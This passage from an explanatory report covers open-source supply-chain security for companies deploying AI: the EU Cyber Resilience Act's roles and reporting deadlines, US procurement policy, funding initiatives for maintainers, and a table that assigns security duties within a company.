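| A company with a paid version and a nearly identical free one | Manufacturer of the paid version, steward of the free one |
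| A registry that only hosts packages | Hosting alone creates no duties as a distributor |

A steward must write a security policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with the authorities. It must also report some exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents. It does not have to certify the software, and authorities cannot fine it for breaking these rules.

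The categories are less clear in practice. Alliancy's *Avec le CRA la responsabilité devient un produit comme les autres* describes companies that publish open code and sell support for it, and foundations that control a project's brand without selling the software. Benjamin Jean of the consultancy inno³ told the magazine that the main test is who governs the project and decides on releases.

The October attack on LiteLLM may fall between the categories. The company behind LiteLLM has paying customers, but the malicious version was in the free package. If the company counts as that package's steward, it probably had no duty under the Act to report the attack, because stewards' reporting duties begin only in December 2027, according to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*. A manufacturer that had shipped the malicious version inside its own product probably had to report it.

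Article 25 could eventually help with free components. It lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes in which a developer, a user or someone else has a component assessed against the Act's requirements. One assessment could spare many companies the same work. A company that depends on a volunteer's loader could also pay for the assessment.

### Dates and reporting deadlines

The Act's two main dates appear unchanged. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. Law firms writing that month still gave 11 December 2027 as the start date for the remaining duties. According to the EU's official website, the Act has been amended, so companies should check the current text before planning around the later date.

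Manufacturers now have to report two sorts of event through a single EU platform. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the deadlines.

| Event | Early warning | Fuller notice | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | 24 hours | 72 hours | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |
| A severe security incident | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the fuller notice |

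The first two deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, a manufacturer is aware once it is reasonably certain after a quick initial assessment. Manufacturers must report an attack on the channel that delivers a product's updates, but not a flaw that a researcher has found and nobody has exploited. The reporting duty also covers products that were on sale before September 2026, whereas the December 2027 rules apply to older products only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

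OpenSSF warned in June that 66% of open-source practitioners were unprepared for the Act's deadline and unaware of it, according to *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026). *Eclipse Foundation Releases Free Toolkit to Help SMEs Prepare* (Loungou, 2026) describes free, EU-funded tools that help smaller firms identify components and prepare the documents.

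### AI that customers use only online

The Act usually does not cover software that customers only access on the supplier's servers. It does cover remote processing that a product needs in order to work, if the manufacturer developed that processing or had it developed. Whether the Act covers an assistant can therefore depend on how the company supplies it.

| How the company offers its assistant | Likely position |
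|---|---|
| Through a web browser only | Outside the Act |
| Through a phone app that needs the company's server | The app and the server functions it needs are covered |
| As software that customers install on their own servers | Covered |

The company behind the browser-only assistant probably has no duty under the CRA to check its components, even if a competitor whose product is covered uses the same loader and gateway. NIS2, an EU directive on network security, applies to cloud providers of medium size or larger and can require them to take supply-chain measures. A small AI company may fall outside both the CRA and NIS2. The EU's AI Act also sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, which products covered by the CRA can generally meet by complying with the CRA.

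Before the final guidance appeared, Mondaq's client alert warned online providers not to assume that they were exempt. This is still sensible advice, because a company that adds a desktop program to its web service may become a manufacturer without realizing it.

### The position in the United States

US policy has relied more on government purchasing than on a general product law. After a 2021 executive order, federal agencies had to collect a signed statement (an attestation) that a supplier followed secure development practices, and they could also ask for an SBOM. In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget withdrew the government-wide attestation requirement and let each agency decide what evidence it needs, which can still include an attestation or an SBOM. The policy has changed more than once, so suppliers should check each contract.

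A US agency can ask an online AI service for evidence about its components, but the CRA generally does not require such services to provide it. The CRA does protect every buyer of a covered product, while a private US customer gets only the protections it negotiates.

In July 2026 the US government also launched Gold Eagle, a programme to receive vulnerability reports and speed up patching. According to Poireault, the White House said it would use existing authorities and resources, which suggests no new duties for companies and no new budget for maintainers.

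### Where the money goes

Zorz's article on six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, compares the income of two large foundations. The Linux Foundation brought in $292.2 million in 2024. The Apache Software Foundation, whose projects run on volunteer labour and sponsorships, brought in $2.4 million, less than 1% as much. Neither figure shows how much money reached maintainers. Most users pay nothing, and the difference between the foundations suggests that funding depends on more than how widely people use a project's code.

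In March 2026, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for handling AI-generated reports. If the money were divided equally among the 680 projects that had received reports from Anthropic by November, each would get about $18,000, which might pay for a short audit or a few months of part-time work. In the announcement, Greg Kroah-Hartman said that grants alone would not solve the problem, though he expected OpenSSF's staff to help sort the reports.

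Companies also announced at least five joint initiatives between May and July 2026:

- **Lightwell**, from IBM and Red Hat, has a $5 billion investment behind it. A Red Hat engineer told Poireault that it is meant to serve the company's enterprise customers.
- **Akrites** brings together about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Linux Foundation (2026) describes a shared team that responds to security incidents and a single process for disclosing flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the founding members will contribute money, engineers and expertise.
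- **The Open Secure AI Alliance**, which NVIDIA introduced, has more than 40 members. Converge Digest lists mostly contributions of technology, such as Microsoft's vulnerability scanner and Hugging Face's safetensors format.
- **Athena**, led by the security company Chainguard, and **OSERA**, from a Linux Foundation group for the financial industry, are the other two.

These are mostly commitments, so it is hard to tell how much has reached the people who maintain small projects. Safetensors was already available before the alliance existed. Lightwell's $5 billion is 400 times the size of the grants, but seems to be mainly an investment in a commercial service. Its customers may get tested fixes sooner, and maintainers benefit if Red Hat passes the fixes on to them. CX Today's *AI Cybersecurity Needs Collective Defense, But Multiplying Alliances Risk Confusing Enterprise Buyers* warns that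 so many overlapping groups may leave companies unsure which to rely on.

### Does paying maintainers improve security?

There is little direct evidence on how funding affects security practices. The Atlantic Council suggests that Scorecard data could support research on this question, so it evidently considers the question open. In OpenSSF's survey, dedicated security teams made fixes faster, but that doesn't answer the question.

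Payment should at least help where time is the main constraint, as it was for curl. It helps less when nobody directs the money at a particular weakness. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft had the pickle flaw despite their budgets, and the outside specialists LiteLLM hired did not prevent the October attack. Funding is more likely to work if the funder pays for a specific result, such as separating publishing from testing, and then checks that it happened.

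Some maintainers object that payment comes with duties they do not want. A volunteer can ignore a report for a month, but a paying customer may expect an answer the next day. The curl project, for example, kept supporting its paying customers during its July break. Payment might also change a maintainer's legal position. According to the CRA's preamble, charging more for technical support than it actually costs to provide can count as commercial activity.

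A company can give a maintainer money without requiring a service contract. Under the Commission's guidance, a donation link does not make a project commercial, even if donations exceed its costs, unless people effectively have to donate to get the software. Offering separate paid support does not by itself place the free software on the market either. The guidance is more lenient than the preamble and does not bind the courts, so a maintainer who earns a substantial profit from support should get legal advice. A company can also pay someone else to reproduce reports and test fixes, which helps the maintainer without adding an obligation. If the maintainer wants neither money nor help, the company has to plan to patch or replace the component itself.

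### Who should carry the cost

There is a good case for making adopters responsible for the checks, because they profit from the software and know their own installations best. The CRA applies this reasoning to products. But if a thousand companies each review the same loader, they duplicate a great deal of work. Many also lack the skills. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's head of security, told Poireault that banks had used AI models to find vulnerabilities they were "not equipped to fix".

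The Atlantic Council wants AI developers to take on more of the burden, because their models produce many of the reports. It asks them to provide infrastructure, guidance and direct support, and to publish more data. When it wrote in June, Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of the 1,611 entries on its dashboard. AI developers also depend on this software, and the attack on axios affected a tool that OpenAI used. Attackers may find the same flaws, which is a reason to keep looking for them but not a reason to leave the extra work to unpaid maintainers. AWS, which sells AI services and helped to fund the grants, accepts that responsibility should not fall entirely on overwhelmed maintainers.

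Governments could pay for components that everyone needs but no single company will fund, including unglamorous libraries that companies overlook. Gates, Givropoulou and Karhu (2026), in *How the EU’s Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source*, welcome the European Commission's new open-source strategy and a proposed European Maintenance Instrument. They work for OpenForum Europe, which has campaigned for such policies for years. The instrument is still only a proposal, and public programmes may be too slow for flaws that attackers exploit within days.

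Maintainers have the most control over a component, since nobody else can publish a fix under its name. It seems fair to expect them to protect their accounts and to say openly when they can no longer maintain the project. Asking them to review code for companies that pay them nothing is much harder to justify.

The most workable split is probably to make each party responsible for the work it creates or can best reduce. Adopters would check and contain the components they use, and AI developers would pay for verifying and helping to fix the flaws their models find. Governments would support shared components that still lack funding. A company acting alone can put only the adopters' part in place.

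### A division of duties for a company deploying AI

The company can assign the duties below to named people. In a small company, one person may hold several of them, but someone else should approve any risk that person wants to accept. The table lists no duties for maintainers because the licence does not entitle the company to their time.

| Duty | Responsible | Evidence for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
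| Review a component's design and maintainers before adopting it | Component owner, a named engineer | A dated record of each gap and the chosen protection |
| Keep an SBOM for every release, with an owner for each direct dependency and the packages it brings in | Platform team | The SBOM matches the packages on a running server |
| Limit each component's network access and credentials | Platform team | Results of connection tests from inside the component |
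| Read changes to the lock file and install updates on schedule | Component owner | Approved changes, and a retry date for each failed update |
| Fix or block flaws that outsiders can reach within 24 hours | Person on duty | Times of the advisory, decision and fix for the last three cases |
| Report flaws to maintainers and share tested fixes | Security team | Copies of the reports and any replies |
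| Decide which products the CRA covers, and meet its reporting deadlines | Legal and security teams | A written decision for each product, and a rehearsed 24-hour report |
| Support critical components that have few maintainers, or prepare to replace them | Budget holder | Payments or staff time, or a tested replacement plan |
| Tell customers which checks the company performs | Product manager | Contract terms, and an SBOM for customers who ask |
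| Accept any remaining risk | Senior manager | A signed decision with an expiry date |

An auditor can pick five packages at random from a running server, including at least two transitive dependencies, and go through the table for each one. If nobody can name the person responsible for a package, the company has probably not assigned these duties in practice, even if its policy looks complete.
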